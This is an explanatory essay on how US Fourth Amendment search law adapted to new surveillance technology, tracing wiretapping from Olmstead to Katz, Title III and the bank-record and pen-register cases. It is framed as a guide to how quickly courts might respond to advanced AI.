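# What surveillance law's adaptation to new technologies predicts about courts handling advanced AI

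## Search law, how a case reaches the Supreme Court, and how delay is counted

In the United States, the main constitutional limit on police surveillance is the Fourth Amendment, which took effect in 1791 and bars unreasonable searches. Telephones, heat scanners, satellite trackers and smartphones all came later, and no one has amended the text to account for them. Judges, above all the nine justices of the Supreme Court, have instead decided one device at a time whether police who use it are carrying out a search. The Court's surveillance technology cases run from *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), about wiretaps, to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), about phone locations that police obtained from Google.

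The law has tended to lag behind new technology. Smith (2018), a former federal magistrate judge, suggested in *The Carpenter Chronicle* that the Supreme Court may last have been fully in step with communication technology on the day in 1844 when Samuel Morse sent the first long-distance telegraph message from the Court's chambers in the Capitol basement. He attributed part of the lag to legislatures and courts responding to new police tools without much coordination.

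That lag is the reason to study search law when forecasting how courts will handle advanced AI, meaning AI systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier, including agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that case law on AI and surveillance has barely begun. But search law is a long, well-documented record of the Supreme Court applying the same constitutional text to one new technology after another. Police surveillance is only part of what courts will face with AI, which weakens any forecast based on search law.

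### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment is a single sentence, quoted in full on the National Constitution Center's *Fourth Amendment* page. Its first half protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from "unreasonable searches and seizures". Its second half allows a warrant only "upon probable cause". Someone must back the request with an oath, and the warrant must identify in detail where officers may search and whom or what they may seize.

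The Fourth Amendment does not define a search, so courts supplied a definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, police conduct a search if they meet either of two tests. Under the older trespass test, they search when they physically intrude on a protected place or thing to get information, for example by climbing through a kitchen window. Under the test that courts drew from *Katz v. United States* (1967), they search when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, even if they never touch anything.

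Most disputes over a new technology depend on this threshold, because the Amendment does not cover an act that is not a search, and police then need neither a judge's approval nor a good reason. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Chatrie* that officers cannot know in advance what a method will turn up, so whether it is a search does not change with what they find.

A search must also be reasonable. When police are looking for evidence of a crime, that generally means they need a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission to search. The judge, often a magistrate, must find probable cause, a "fair probability" that the place holds evidence of a crime. This standard falls well short of proof. The warrant must also name what officers may search. For example, an officer who wants to open a suspect's locker has to explain under oath why the stolen watches are likely to be in it, and the warrant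 will cover only that locker. The most prominent exception to the warrant requirement is for emergencies.

The Amendment sets no penalty for violating it, and the Court supplied none until 1914. That year, according to *Davis v. United States*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, the justices adopted what became the exclusionary rule, under which courts generally keep evidence from an unconstitutional search out of a criminal trial. At first the rule bound only federal officers. The justices extended it to the states in 1961 and have been cutting it back since. They once treated exclusion as a constitutional requirement. They now treat it as a tool for deterring police misconduct, and say judges should use it only where the deterrence is worth the loss of good evidence.

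The largest of these limits is the good-faith exception, established in *United States v. Alberto Leon* (1984). Courts still admit evidence from an unlawful search if police reasonably relied on a warrant or on the law as it then stood. If police had a warrant, a defendant can defeat the exception only in limited ways, such as by showing that the officer's sworn statement was knowingly false, that the magistrate approved the warrant without really reviewing it, or that the warrant was so defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

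Willie Davis lost his appeal in 2011 because of the good-faith exception. Police in Greenville, Alabama, had arrested him during a traffic stop, handcuffed him and put him in a patrol car. Then they searched the car he had been riding in and found a gun in his jacket. Court rulings in force in that part of the country allowed this kind of search. While his appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Gant* (2009) that such searches were unconstitutional. The police had therefore violated Davis's rights, but the gun could still be used as evidence against him because the officers had followed the law as it stood at the time. By then, the Congressional Research Service judged, admitting such evidence had become the norm, which leaves defendants with less reason to challenge an old ruling.

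### From a trial court to the Supreme Court

The first delay comes before any court is involved, and it can be the longest. Police may use a new method for years without anyone outside the force knowing. People who are searched but never charged have no trial in which to object, and a defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the objection. A challenge starts only when prosecutors charge someone based partly on evidence from the new method, and that person finds out about the method and decides to contest it.

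A challenge to a search normally begins with a motion to suppress, a request that the trial judge apply the exclusionary rule. In *Chatrie*, a man robbed a Virginia credit union on May 20, 2019. On June 14 police applied for a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify devices that were inside a set area at a set time, and Google's response led them to Okello Chatrie. In 2022 the trial court found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds. The ruling came nearly three years after the robbery and bound no other court.

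An appeal goes next to one of the federal courts of appeals, most of which cover regions called circuits. A three-judge panel hears the case first, and the full court may then rehear it "en banc." Chatrie's panel held in 2024 that police had conducted no search. The full Fourth Circuit, whose region includes Virginia, reheard the case and in 2025 affirmed his conviction in one sentence. Its judges split seven to seven on whether a search had occurred, so after three more years police in the region still had no settled answer.

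Meanwhile the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment forbids. A disagreement between appeals courts, called a circuit split, gives a case its best chance of reaching the Supreme Court. The justices choose which cases to hear, a process called certiorari. Under the Court's Rule 10, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Supreme Court Rule 10*, review is "not a matter of right, but of judicial discretion". The first reason the rule lists for granting review is a conflict between two federal appeals courts, or between one of them and a state's highest court.

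The justices often leave a split among the appeals courts unresolved so that they can see more arguments and more sets of facts before they rule, a practice that lawyers call percolation. It probably makes for better rulings, but it adds years of delay. Most petitioners wait and never have their cases heard. According to the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), the Court received 3,856 filings in the term that began in October 2024 and heard argument in 73 cases across all of federal law, or about one for every 53 filings.

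Chatrie's case moved quickly once the justices took it. They heard argument on April 27, 2026 and ruled on June 29, a little over seven years after the robbery. The case had spent most of that time in the trial court and the court of appeals. The justices held only that police had conducted a search, and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

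The justices cannot speed this up, because the Constitution gives federal courts power only over actual disputes. They may not issue advisory opinions, which are rulings that do not affect the rights of the parties. They therefore cannot rule on a new device until a litigant brings them a case about it. The justices disagreed about how this limit applied in *Chatrie*. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the majority's opinion advisory because most of the Fourth Circuit's judges had already found good faith, so Chatrie would almost certainly lose whatever the justices said about searches. The majority replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith in light of the new ruling, and that *Leon* had expressly allowed courts to settle the Fourth Amendment question first, to guide police. Alito accepted that the Court had jurisdiction, so his objection was about whether it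 was prudent to decide the question.

### How a ruling lasts, shrinks or falls

Under the doctrine of stare decisis, courts follow a Supreme Court ruling as precedent in later cases with similar facts. The Congressional Research Service, in a report on how the Court overrules constitutional decisions, distinguishes a vertical duty, which requires lower courts to follow the Supreme Court strictly, from a horizontal one, under which the Supreme Court follows its own precedents unless it has strong grounds to do otherwise. The vertical duty matters for delay because once the justices have held that some police method is not a search, a trial judge who thinks them plainly wrong must still reject the next defendant's motion, and so must the appeals court.

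Only the justices can overrule their own decision, and disagreeing with it is not supposed to be enough. They consider how well it was reasoned, whether lower courts can apply it, whether it fits related decisions, whether the understanding of the underlying facts has changed, and how much people have come to rely on it. New technology should matter most to the question about facts. The Court has said that stare decisis, the practice of following precedent, "is not an inexorable command", a phrase SCOTUSblog quotes. The justices are a little more willing to overrule constitutional rulings than readings of ordinary statutes, because Congress can rewrite a statute, while amendments have undone only five of the Court's precedents.

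Still, overruling is rare. The Pew Research Center, in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, counted 236 overruling decisions among the 29,202 the Court issued through its 2024 term, or under 1%. Criminal procedure, the field to which most search cases belong, accounted for 27% of the overruling decisions but only 11% of all decisions. The overruled precedents had stood for about 29 years on average, and for about 38 in the latest twenty terms. These averages leave out doubtful rulings that have not yet been overturned, so they are a poor guide to how long a mistake can last.

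More often the justices narrow a precedent without overruling it. *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (Re, 2014) classifies the ways a court can treat a precedent by whether the precedent, on its best reading, covers the new case and whether the court applies it.

| | Best reading covers the new case | Best reading does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Court applies the precedent | Following | Extending |
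| Court does not apply it | Narrowing | Distinguishing |

Narrowing is the contentious category. Barry Friedman, another law professor, calls it "stealth overruling" and objects that it lets the justices change the Constitution's meaning out of public view. Re answers that it is hardly stealthy, since dissenting justices complain loudly and reporters read dissents, and that a court often has good reason to limit a ruling it would not abolish. His examples include *Gant*, the decision that came too late to help Davis. Re has the stronger argument about secrecy. Friedman's complaint still points to a practical difficulty in measuring how fast the law changes, because a ruling that is narrowed gradually has no clear end date.

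*Chatrie* is a recent example of how hard it can be to tell whether a court has narrowed an old case or only distinguished it, because the answer depends on what a reader thinks the old case meant. In 2026 the government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which held that police had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to help them tail a car. The majority left *Knotts* standing and said it was only distinguishing the case, which concerned a rudimentary device and movements on public roads. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer tailing him for the same time would not be conducting one. He also wondered whether the majority meant to give "a quiet burial" to the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily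 given to someone else, such as a bank.

Re (2016), in *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, found that appeals courts also sometimes interpret Supreme Court rulings, including some on police searches, more narrowly than the most persuasive reading would. This lets them update an obsolete precedent without waiting for the Court, though the law may then differ from one region to the next.

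### Three measures of delay

How slow the courts have been depends on which event the delay is counted from. The use-to-ruling delay is the number of years from the first known police use of a technology to the Supreme Court's first ruling on it. The act-to-ruling delay runs from the disputed act in a case to the Court's decision. The ruling-to-reversal delay runs from a ruling to the later ruling that overturns it or sharply limits it.

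Suppose police have a sensor that they clip to the public sewer outside a house to detect traces of drugs. One police force quietly starts using it in 1960, and others follow. In 1984 officers use it on a man named Doe, whose lawyer discovers the source of the tip and moves to suppress the evidence. The trial judge denies the motion in 1985, and the appeals court affirms in 1987. In 1988 another appeals court rules the opposite way in a different case. In 1990 the Supreme Court takes Doe's case and holds that using the sensor is not a search, because nobody expects privacy in what they flush away. By 2019 the same sensors can detect a household's medicines and pregnancies, and the Court overrules its 1990 decision in a new case.

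The act-to-ruling delay in Doe's case is six years, but the use-to-ruling delay is thirty. The ruling-to-reversal delay is another twenty-nine, so a household wanting protection from the sensor would have waited fifty-nine years from its first use. If police had first used the sensor on Doe, in 1984, the use-to-ruling delay would have been six years instead of thirty, even though the courts worked no faster.

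The first measure is always a minimum, because police forces do not announce their methods and evidence of earlier use may still emerge. The third cannot be calculated for a ruling that still stands. Where the justices have narrowed a ruling over several cases, someone has to judge which case weakened it most, and careful readers can choose dates a decade apart.

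## Wiretapping: Olmstead (1928) and its reversal in Katz (1967)

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) arose from a bootlegging business that Roy Olmstead ran in Seattle during Prohibition, when the Constitution banned the sale of alcohol. He employed at least fifty people and two seagoing ships, hid liquor in an underground store outside the city, and sold more than $2 million worth a year. Customers ordered by telephone. The main office had three lines, and one of the senior men was always there to take calls.

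In 1924 federal Prohibition agents hired a lineman to tap eight of the group's telephones. He joined wires to the lines in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the partners' houses, without trespassing on the defendants' property. Agents listened for nearly five months and typed up 775 pages of notes. They had no warrant, and Washington state law made tapping a telephone line a misdemeanor. A jury convicted Olmstead, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear only his claim that using the conversations as evidence violated the Constitution.

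The government conceded that if wiretapping was a search, these taps were unreasonable and the evidence inadmissible. The case therefore depended on the definition of a search. On June 4, 1928, about four years after the taps, the Court ruled five to four that the agents had not conducted one.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, relied on the fact that the agents had made no entry and taken nothing tangible. The Fourth Amendment lists persons, houses, papers and effects, which are all physical, and the agents had used "the sense of hearing and that only". The wires outside Olmstead's house, he wrote, were no more part of it than the highways were. He added that anyone who installs a telephone means to project his voice to people outside. Congress could protect the secrecy of calls by making intercepted messages inadmissible, but judges could not do so by giving the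 Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning".

Taft had to distinguish telephone calls from mail, because the Court had said in *Ex parte Jackson* (1878) that officers need a warrant to open a sealed letter, even after it has left the sender's house. He replied that a letter is a physical paper, and that the government had taken charge of letters by giving the Post Office a monopoly and forbidding anyone else to open them, but had not done the same for telephone calls.

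Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, thought a sealed letter and a private telephone call were essentially the same. The government provided the mail as a public service and authorized the telephone as one. If anything, he thought a tap was worse than an opened letter, because agents hear the people at both ends of the line and everyone else who calls. He also showed that the Court had not read the Fourth Amendment literally before. It had found violations when a court ordered a merchant to hand over an invoice, and when a soldier on a supposedly friendly visit took papers from an office, though neither was a search in the ordinary sense.

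Brandeis expected surveillance to become more invasive than wiretapping. He thought the government might one day reproduce a man's papers in court without taking them out of the drawer, or find ways to explore "unexpressed beliefs, thoughts and emotions". He therefore argued that judges had to interpret the Fourth Amendment by its purpose, with future methods in mind. Later justices have often cited his dissent, including in this century's location-tracking cases.

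The four dissenters did not all vote for the same reason. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes was not prepared to say that the Amendment covered Olmstead. He objected to the government profiting from its own officers' crime, which he called "dirty business". Brandeis made that argument as a second ground. Justice Pierce Butler relied only on the Constitution, arguing that the agents had literally searched for evidence and that telephone customers paid for private use of the line. Justice Harlan Stone agreed with all of them. So only three of the nine justices clearly concluded that a wiretap was a search.

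### What a test of physical entry left out

Under the trespass test, a judge looked at where officers had gone and what they had touched. This is a fair proxy for the loss of privacy in a house search, since officers generally have to enter a house to read the papers inside. A wiretap can invade privacy without an entry. The agents in Seattle learned the contents of five months of calls by tapping wires in a basement and on the street. They would have learned the same things if the lineman had clipped his wires to the telephone on Olmstead's desk, but Taft could not then have relied on the absence of an entry.

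The test also left out how long a search lasted and how many people it affected. Unlike a desk search, a tap can run for as long as someone is willing to listen, and it picks up calls from customers, relatives and lawyers.

Taft's rule followed the words of the Amendment, and police could apply it without guessing what a court would later think. The weakest part of his argument was the claim that callers intend to project their voices outside the house. They do, but only to reach the person at the other end, much as someone who mails a letter intends it only for the recipient.

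### Congress steps in, and police keep tapping

Congress took up Taft's invitation six years later. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could, without the sender's authorization, intercept a communication and divulge its contents. Frank Nardone and three others had smuggled alcohol, and an investigator had put excerpts from 72 tapped conversations in evidence, according to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*. The government argued that Congress had not meant to hamper its own detectives. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that "no person" included federal agents and that an agent who repeats a call in court divulges it. When the case returned in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up what they heard. But a defendant first had to prove that someone had tapped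 the line, which is hard to do when the tapping is secret.

So within a decade of *Olmstead*, federal prosecutors could no longer use wiretaps at trial, although the Fourth Amendment still allowed them. Wiretapping continued, partly because section 605 had little effect in state courts, where most criminal trials take place. In *Schwartz v. Texas* (1952), the Supreme Court let state judges admit intercepted calls, even though an officer who testified about them broke federal law.

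The criminal penalties did not help either. When the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Schwartz* in *Lee v. Florida* (1968), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that research had found no reported prosecution of a law enforcement officer under section 605 in the 34 years since Congress passed it. In a 1928 brief that Brandeis quoted in a footnote, lawyers for the telephone companies had warned that making wiretapping a crime would not be enough if courts went on accepting the evidence.

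Federal agents also tapped phones for purposes other than gathering trial evidence. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt took the position that the *Nardone* rulings did not apply to national security, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Supreme Court Limits Wiretapping*. Attorney General Edward Levi later told the Church Committee, a Senate panel that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, that the Justice Department had allowed warrantless electronic surveillance in certain circumstances since at least 1931, except for two months in 1940. The committee found that the FBI needed the Attorney General's approval for each ordinary wiretap but sometimes planted microphones under a blanket permission.

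Local police had started earlier. According to Justice Tom Clark's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Berger v. New York* (1967), a case about a state eavesdropping law, a New York legislative committee found around 1917 that police were tapping lines with the telephone company's help, despite an 1895 state law against it. Police were therefore tapping phones eleven years or more before the Court ruled on the practice in *Olmstead*. During Prohibition, taps were the main source of information police used for prosecutions. By 1967, 36 states prohibited wiretapping, but 27 of those allowed officials to do it with authorization.

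New York was one of them. Its constitution, as amended in 1938, let a judge approve a tap if there was "reasonable ground to believe that evidence of crime" might be found. The orders became routine. In the New York Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Interception of Telephone Communications of Anonymous* (1955), trial judge Hofstadter admitted that he had signed such orders "with much misgiving", mostly in gambling cases. According to a later court decision on Leagle, a case-law website, the Manhattan district attorney's office obtained 107 wiretap and eavesdropping orders, covering 39 locations, between October 1960 and June 1964 in a single investigation into police involvement in gambling.

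### A matter of inches

Section 605 protected only messages in transmission, so defendants whom officers had overheard through a wall had to rely on the Fourth Amendment. Judges then had to decide in each case whether a device had physically intruded.

The U.S. Supreme Court first considered such a device in *Goldman v. United States* (1942). Federal agents suspected several lawyers of bankruptcy fraud. With the building superintendent's help, they entered one lawyer's office at night and put a listening apparatus in the partition wall, with a wire running to the office next door. When it failed to work the next afternoon, they used a detectaphone they had also brought, which picked up sound when they held it against their own side of the wall.

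Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the agents had not conducted a search. He acknowledged that if the first device had worked, the defendants could reasonably have claimed that the trespass continued while the agents listened. But the device had failed, and the lower courts had found that the break-in did not materially help the agents use the detectaphone, so the trespass did not support the lawyers' constitutional claim.

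They had also tried to use Taft's own reasoning, arguing that Olmstead had sent his voice out over a wire, whereas they had talked in a private office and meant nobody outside to hear. Roberts thought this distinction "too nice for practical application". Rejecting it left very little of Taft's point about projecting one's voice and made physical entry even more important. Chief Justice Stone, who had dissented in *Olmstead*, and Justice Felix Frankfurter said they would gladly have joined a majority to overrule it, but there was none. Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He thought it strange to protect trivial remarks that someone had written down but not a confidential conversation between husband and wife.

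Ten years later, in *On Lee v. United States* (1952), the Court found no violation when an acquaintance wearing a hidden microphone talked with a laundry owner in his shop while another agent listened by radio. The acquaintance had entered with the owner's consent, so again there was no trespass.

The defendants finally won in *Silverman v. United States* (1961). In April 1958, police in Washington, D.C. suspected that gamblers were using a row house and got permission to use the vacant house next door. They pushed a microphone with a foot-long spike under a baseboard and into the shared wall until it touched a heating duct. The duct carried sound from the whole house, and officers listened to conversations on both floors for at least three days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this violated the Fourth Amendment.

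The appeals court had found no violation, since it was "unwilling to believe" that rights should depend on fractions of an inch. Stewart, writing for the Supreme Court, said that the ruling rested on an actual intrusion into the home, not on the technicalities of property law. Yet he declined to go beyond *Goldman* "by even a fraction of an inch". The defendants' lawyers had asked the justices to reconsider *Olmstead*, describing a microphone that could pick up a conversation 300 yards away and other devices that would need no contact with a building. Stewart replied that the facts did not require them to. Justice William Douglas agreed with the result but objected that the Court was comparing cases "on irrelevant facts", since the loss of privacy is the same whether a microphone is on the wall or in it.

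The next case, *Clinton v. Virginia* (1964), showed that Douglas was right. Police had used another spiked microphone. The Court reversed the conviction in a few lines, and Clark explained that he joined only because the spike had gone in far enough to be "an actual trespass". Police could learn from these opinions that a better microphone, one that worked from outside, needed no warrant, so the rule gave the least protection against the most capable devices.

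*Berger*, decided in June 1967, was the last of these cases before *Katz*. A bar owner had complained that New York liquor officials wanted bribes, and a judge let investigators put recorders in two offices for sixty days each. The recordings showed Ralph Berger acting as a go-between, and the prosecution conceded that it had no other evidence against him. Justice Clark wrote for the Court that the law "has not kept pace" with the new devices. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covers conversations and that recording them with a hidden device is a search.

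This time a judge had approved the recording, so the Court had to decide whether the order was good enough. Clark found the New York law far too loose. It did not require police to believe that any particular crime had taken place, or to describe the conversations they were after. One showing of cause allowed two months of listening, which a judge could extend just because it was in the public interest. Officers could keep listening after they had recorded the conversation they wanted, and did not have to report back to the judge on what they had recorded. But investigators had entered private offices to plant the recorders, so even *Berger* did not require the Court to give up the trespass test.

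### The telephone booth

Charles Katz placed bets by telephone from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, which was a federal crime. FBI agents noticed that he used a public telephone booth at about the same time each morning. In February 1965, without a warrant, they attached a recorder to the outside of the booth and captured his side of six calls. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the agents had not entered the booth.

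In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Katz's conviction by seven votes to one, less than three years after the recordings. Thurgood Marshall, who had just joined the Court, took no part. Stewart again wrote the opinion. He thought both sides were wrong to focus on whether a telephone booth was a "constitutionally protected area", because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". It does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, even at home, but it may protect what he tries to keep private, even in a public place. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass. Stewart answered that Katz had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", not people's eyes. He concluded that the trespass test of *Olmstead* and *Goldman* no longer controlled.

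The agents recorded only when Katz was in the booth, and the one time they picked up someone else by accident, they did not listen. Stewart accepted that a judge could properly have approved this surveillance, but the agents had not sought a warrant, and he would not accept their self-restraint as a substitute.

The government's last argument was that the agents had relied on *Olmstead* and *Goldman*, which were good law when they made the recordings. Stewart rejected this briefly, but it would probably succeed today under the good-faith exception. The government won with essentially the same argument in *Davis v. United States* (2011). If that rule had applied in 1967, Katz could have persuaded the justices to abandon the trespass test and still had his conviction upheld.

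Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter, argued that the words of the Amendment describe tangible things, which a conversation is not. He added that a warrant must describe what officers will seize, and nobody can describe a conversation that has not happened yet. His historical argument is harder to answer. English common law had condemned eavesdropping as a nuisance, so the framers knew about the practice and could have banned the use of what eavesdroppers heard, but chose not to. Black did not think it was the Court's job to bring the Amendment "into harmony with the times", since that would make the justices a permanent constitutional convention.

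One reply to Black is that the framers also knew an eavesdropper had to stand within earshot, where people could catch him or lower their voices. Katz could not protect himself in either way from a recorder on the roof of the booth. This reply does not answer Black's point about the text, which may still persuade a reader who starts from the ordinary meaning of "seizure."

### How one justice's concurrence became the test

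Stewart's opinion made clear that a search did not require a physical intrusion. He wrote that the agents had violated the privacy on which Katz "justifiably relied", but he did not make clear how a trial judge should tell when reliance was justified.

Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the opinion and wrote separately to supply the test it lacked. A person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. A man at home normally meets both requirements, but someone who talks loudly in the open fails the second even if he hoped for privacy. Harlan thought that deciding what protection people have usually still required considering the place, and he described the booth as a "temporarily private place" while Katz was in it. He called the old requirement of physical entry "bad physics as well as bad law".

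This is now the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. No other justice signed Harlan's concurrence, so it had no binding force. But he had joined the majority, and he presented his two requirements as a summary of what earlier cases had established, so judges could use them to explain Stewart's opinion without contradicting it. The requirements were also much easier to use. The Court borrowed Harlan's phrase within six months, in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a case about police frisks, and adopted his two questions as its method in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Teaching American History's *Katz v. US* describes the test as the basic constitutional guide for police and courts ever since, though the Court held in 2012 that it had supplemented the trespass test without abolishing it.

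Under Harlan's test, a search no longer depended on inches of physical intrusion, but it did depend on what people expect. Those expectations depend on what people know about surveillance, so a method may stop being a search because it has become common and familiar. The test also leaves judges to decide which expectations society considers reasonable. Stewart's opinion did not explain whether someone who gives information to a company, as every telephone customer does, has knowingly exposed it to the public.

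### Why the Court reversed itself

Stewart argued that later decisions had "eroded" *Olmstead* until it had no support left. Black called this untrue. The majority relied on *Silverman*, where the Court had expressly refused to reconsider *Olmstead* and had repeatedly stressed the physical intrusion. It also relied on *Warden v. Hayden* (1967), which was about clothing that police seized.

Each of them was partly right. Taft had given two grounds, which Justia's *Electronic Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment* sets out separately: the agents had not trespassed, and a conversation could not be seized. The second ground was already gone by *Katz*. Chan Robles' *Nontelephonic Electronic Surveillance* notes that the justices in effect abandoned it in *Silverman* without mentioning it, and they said so openly in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) and in *Berger*. The first ground stood until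 *Katz*. In every earlier case where the Court protected a conversation, officers had physically intruded somewhere.

Turnover on the Court does not explain the reversal very well. None of the nine justices who decided *Olmstead* was still on the Court in 1967, but only Stone remained by 1942, when the Court kept the rule. Five of the seven justices in the *Katz* majority had also taken part in *Silverman* six years earlier, and Justice Stewart wrote both opinions.

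The public had also learned a lot about bugging in the meantime. In the 1950s investigators found a private listening post on 55th Street in Manhattan. According to Bunk, a history website, its operators had tapped the telephones of an art gallery, a modeling agency and two drug companies, among others, and representatives of Pfizer had paid more than $60,000 to spy on the two drug companies. The justices followed the subject too. Stewart cited congressional hearings and a 1959 book, *The Eavesdroppers*, in his *Silverman* opinion, and Clark described microphones hidden in fountain pens and cuff links in *Berger*. All this probably made them more willing to act, although they already knew much of it when they declined to act in 1961.

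In *Katz* itself, Stewart mentioned only one social change. He wrote that ruling for the government would ignore the "vital role" of the public telephone in private communication. This was a good reason to protect callers, but Butler had already given it in 1928, when he listed the doctors, lawyers, parents and spouses who relied on the telephone for private conversations. The telephone's importance explains why *Olmstead* was a mistake but does little to explain why the correction took 39 years.

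Two less dramatic explanations account better for the timing. One is that the justices ran out of narrow ways to side with a defendant. In *Silverman* they could rule against the police because of the spike and avoid the larger question. *Katz* involved no spike, so if they thought the FBI had gone too far, they had to say that a search does not require physical entry.

The other is that protecting conversations had come to interfere less with police work. As long as nobody knew what a valid eavesdropping warrant required, calling a wiretap a search came close to forbidding wiretaps, as the government's concession in 1928 implied. In *Osborn v. United States* (1966) the Court approved a recording that federal judges had authorized in advance, and in *Berger* Clark explained what made an order invalid. By the end of 1967 Stewart was able to write that a judge could have authorized everything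 the FBI did if agents had asked first. Even Black welcomed that part of the opinion, because he had read *Berger* as making wiretap laws almost impossible to write.

### Title III

Congress responded within six months by passing Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on June 19, 1968. Title III made most private wiretapping and bugging a federal crime and let police do both under a special court order. Its drafters tried to avoid the defects the Supreme Court had identified in *Berger*.

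Only a senior federal official, or a senior prosecutor in a state whose law allows it, may authorize an application for a wiretap. The crime must be on a list of serious offenses. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing it and that the tap will pick up conversations about it. Police must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous, a condition that does not apply to an ordinary house search. An order lasts at most thirty days, and an extension requires a new showing of cause. Officers must stop once they have what they sought and try not to record irrelevant calls. Afterwards the judge has the people named in the order notified, normally within ninety days. Courts exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of these rules. Judges and prosecutors report every order for yearly published statistics.

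The U.S. House of Representatives later printed some of these figures in a hearing record: 33 federal wiretaps in 1969, 182 in 1970 and 285 in 1971. They exclude state and foreign intelligence wiretaps. The 107 orders in one Manhattan investigation were more than three times the 1969 total but well below the 1970 total.

Both the Court and Congress at first left open whether national security wiretaps need a judge's approval. Stewart wrote in a footnote to *Katz* that the case did not settle the question. Justice Byron White thought the President or the Attorney General could approve such taps alone. Douglas replied that neither was a neutral magistrate, and that spies had the same Fourth Amendment rights as gamblers like Katz. Congress wrote into Title III that it was not limiting the President's constitutional power in this area, but did not say what that power was. In 1972, in a case about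 a domestic bombing, the Court held that the government needs a judge's approval before it taps domestic groups for national security reasons.

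## Bank records and dialled numbers: Miller (1976) and Smith (1979)

In *Katz* the Supreme Court protected what people try to keep private but not what they knowingly expose to the public. Much of what people would rather keep to themselves falls between the two because companies have it in their files. The Court held in *Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a customer's bank records, and in *Smith* (1979) that it does not protect the telephone numbers he dials. In both cases it reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company. These two rulings are the core of the third-party doctrine.

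### A depositor's checks

On January 9, 1973, a fire broke out in a warehouse that Mitch Miller rented in Kathleen, Georgia. The warehouse held a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of Miller's two banks, demanding all his records since the previous October. A court clerk had issued the subpoenas blank, and prosecutors had filled them in without review by a judge, for a day when the grand jury was not sitting. Without telling Miller, the banks showed the agents his accounts on microfilm and gave them copies of checks and deposit slips. Prosecutors used the checks at trial to help prove a conspiracy in which he had rented a truck and bought radio equipment and sheet metal.

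The banks had the copies because the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to keep them. An appeals court thought the government had evaded the Fourth Amendment by making banks copy their customers' checks and then asking for the copies. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the records belonged to the banks, which were parties to the transactions. He reasoned that checks were instruments of commerce rather than confidential letters, and that Miller had voluntarily shown them to bank employees. A depositor, he wrote, "takes the risk" that the bank will pass on what he reveals.

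Powell took this idea of risk from cases about defendants who had talked to informers or undercover agents. The comparison is imperfect, because those defendants chose whom to trust, and federal law did not require the people they confided in to keep records, as it did banks. Powell answered that it would make no difference if the banks had been acting for the government.

He did mention a limit, stressing in a footnote that the agents had used "narrowly directed" subpoenas and had not made a wide-ranging inquiry into anyone's personal affairs. Two years earlier, in a case about the same Act, he had written that government intrusion into people's finances would at some point violate legitimate expectations of privacy. But under *Miller*'s reasoning, if a depositor has no Fourth Amendment interest in one check, it is hard to see how he gains one when agents collect ten thousand.

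Justice William Brennan, dissenting, quoted at length from *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), in which a unanimous California Supreme Court had protected bank statements under the state constitution. The California judges reasoned that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account, and that the records add up to a "virtual current biography". Justice Thurgood Marshall complained that the majority, having told depositors in 1974 that it was too early to object to the copying, now found Miller's claim too late. He had warned at the time that this would happen once agents asked for the copies.

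### The numbers Smith dialed

In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. During one call he asked her to step out on her porch, and she saw the car she had described to the police moving slowly past. Officers later spotted the car and traced its license plate to Michael Lee Smith. The next day, without a warrant, they had the telephone company monitor his line with a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials but not the conversation. It recorded a call to McDonough that day. This helped police get a warrant for his home, where they found a phone book with a page turned down at her name.

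In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that using the pen register was not a search. Powell took no part. The Court ruled a little over three years after the conduct at issue, as it had in *Miller*.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, applied Justice Harlan's two questions from *Katz*. He doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they see their long-distance calls on the bill and can read in most phone books that the phone company can help trace obscene calls. Even if Smith did expect secrecy, Blackmun wrote, the expectation was unreasonable because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company and "assumed the risk" that it would tell the police.

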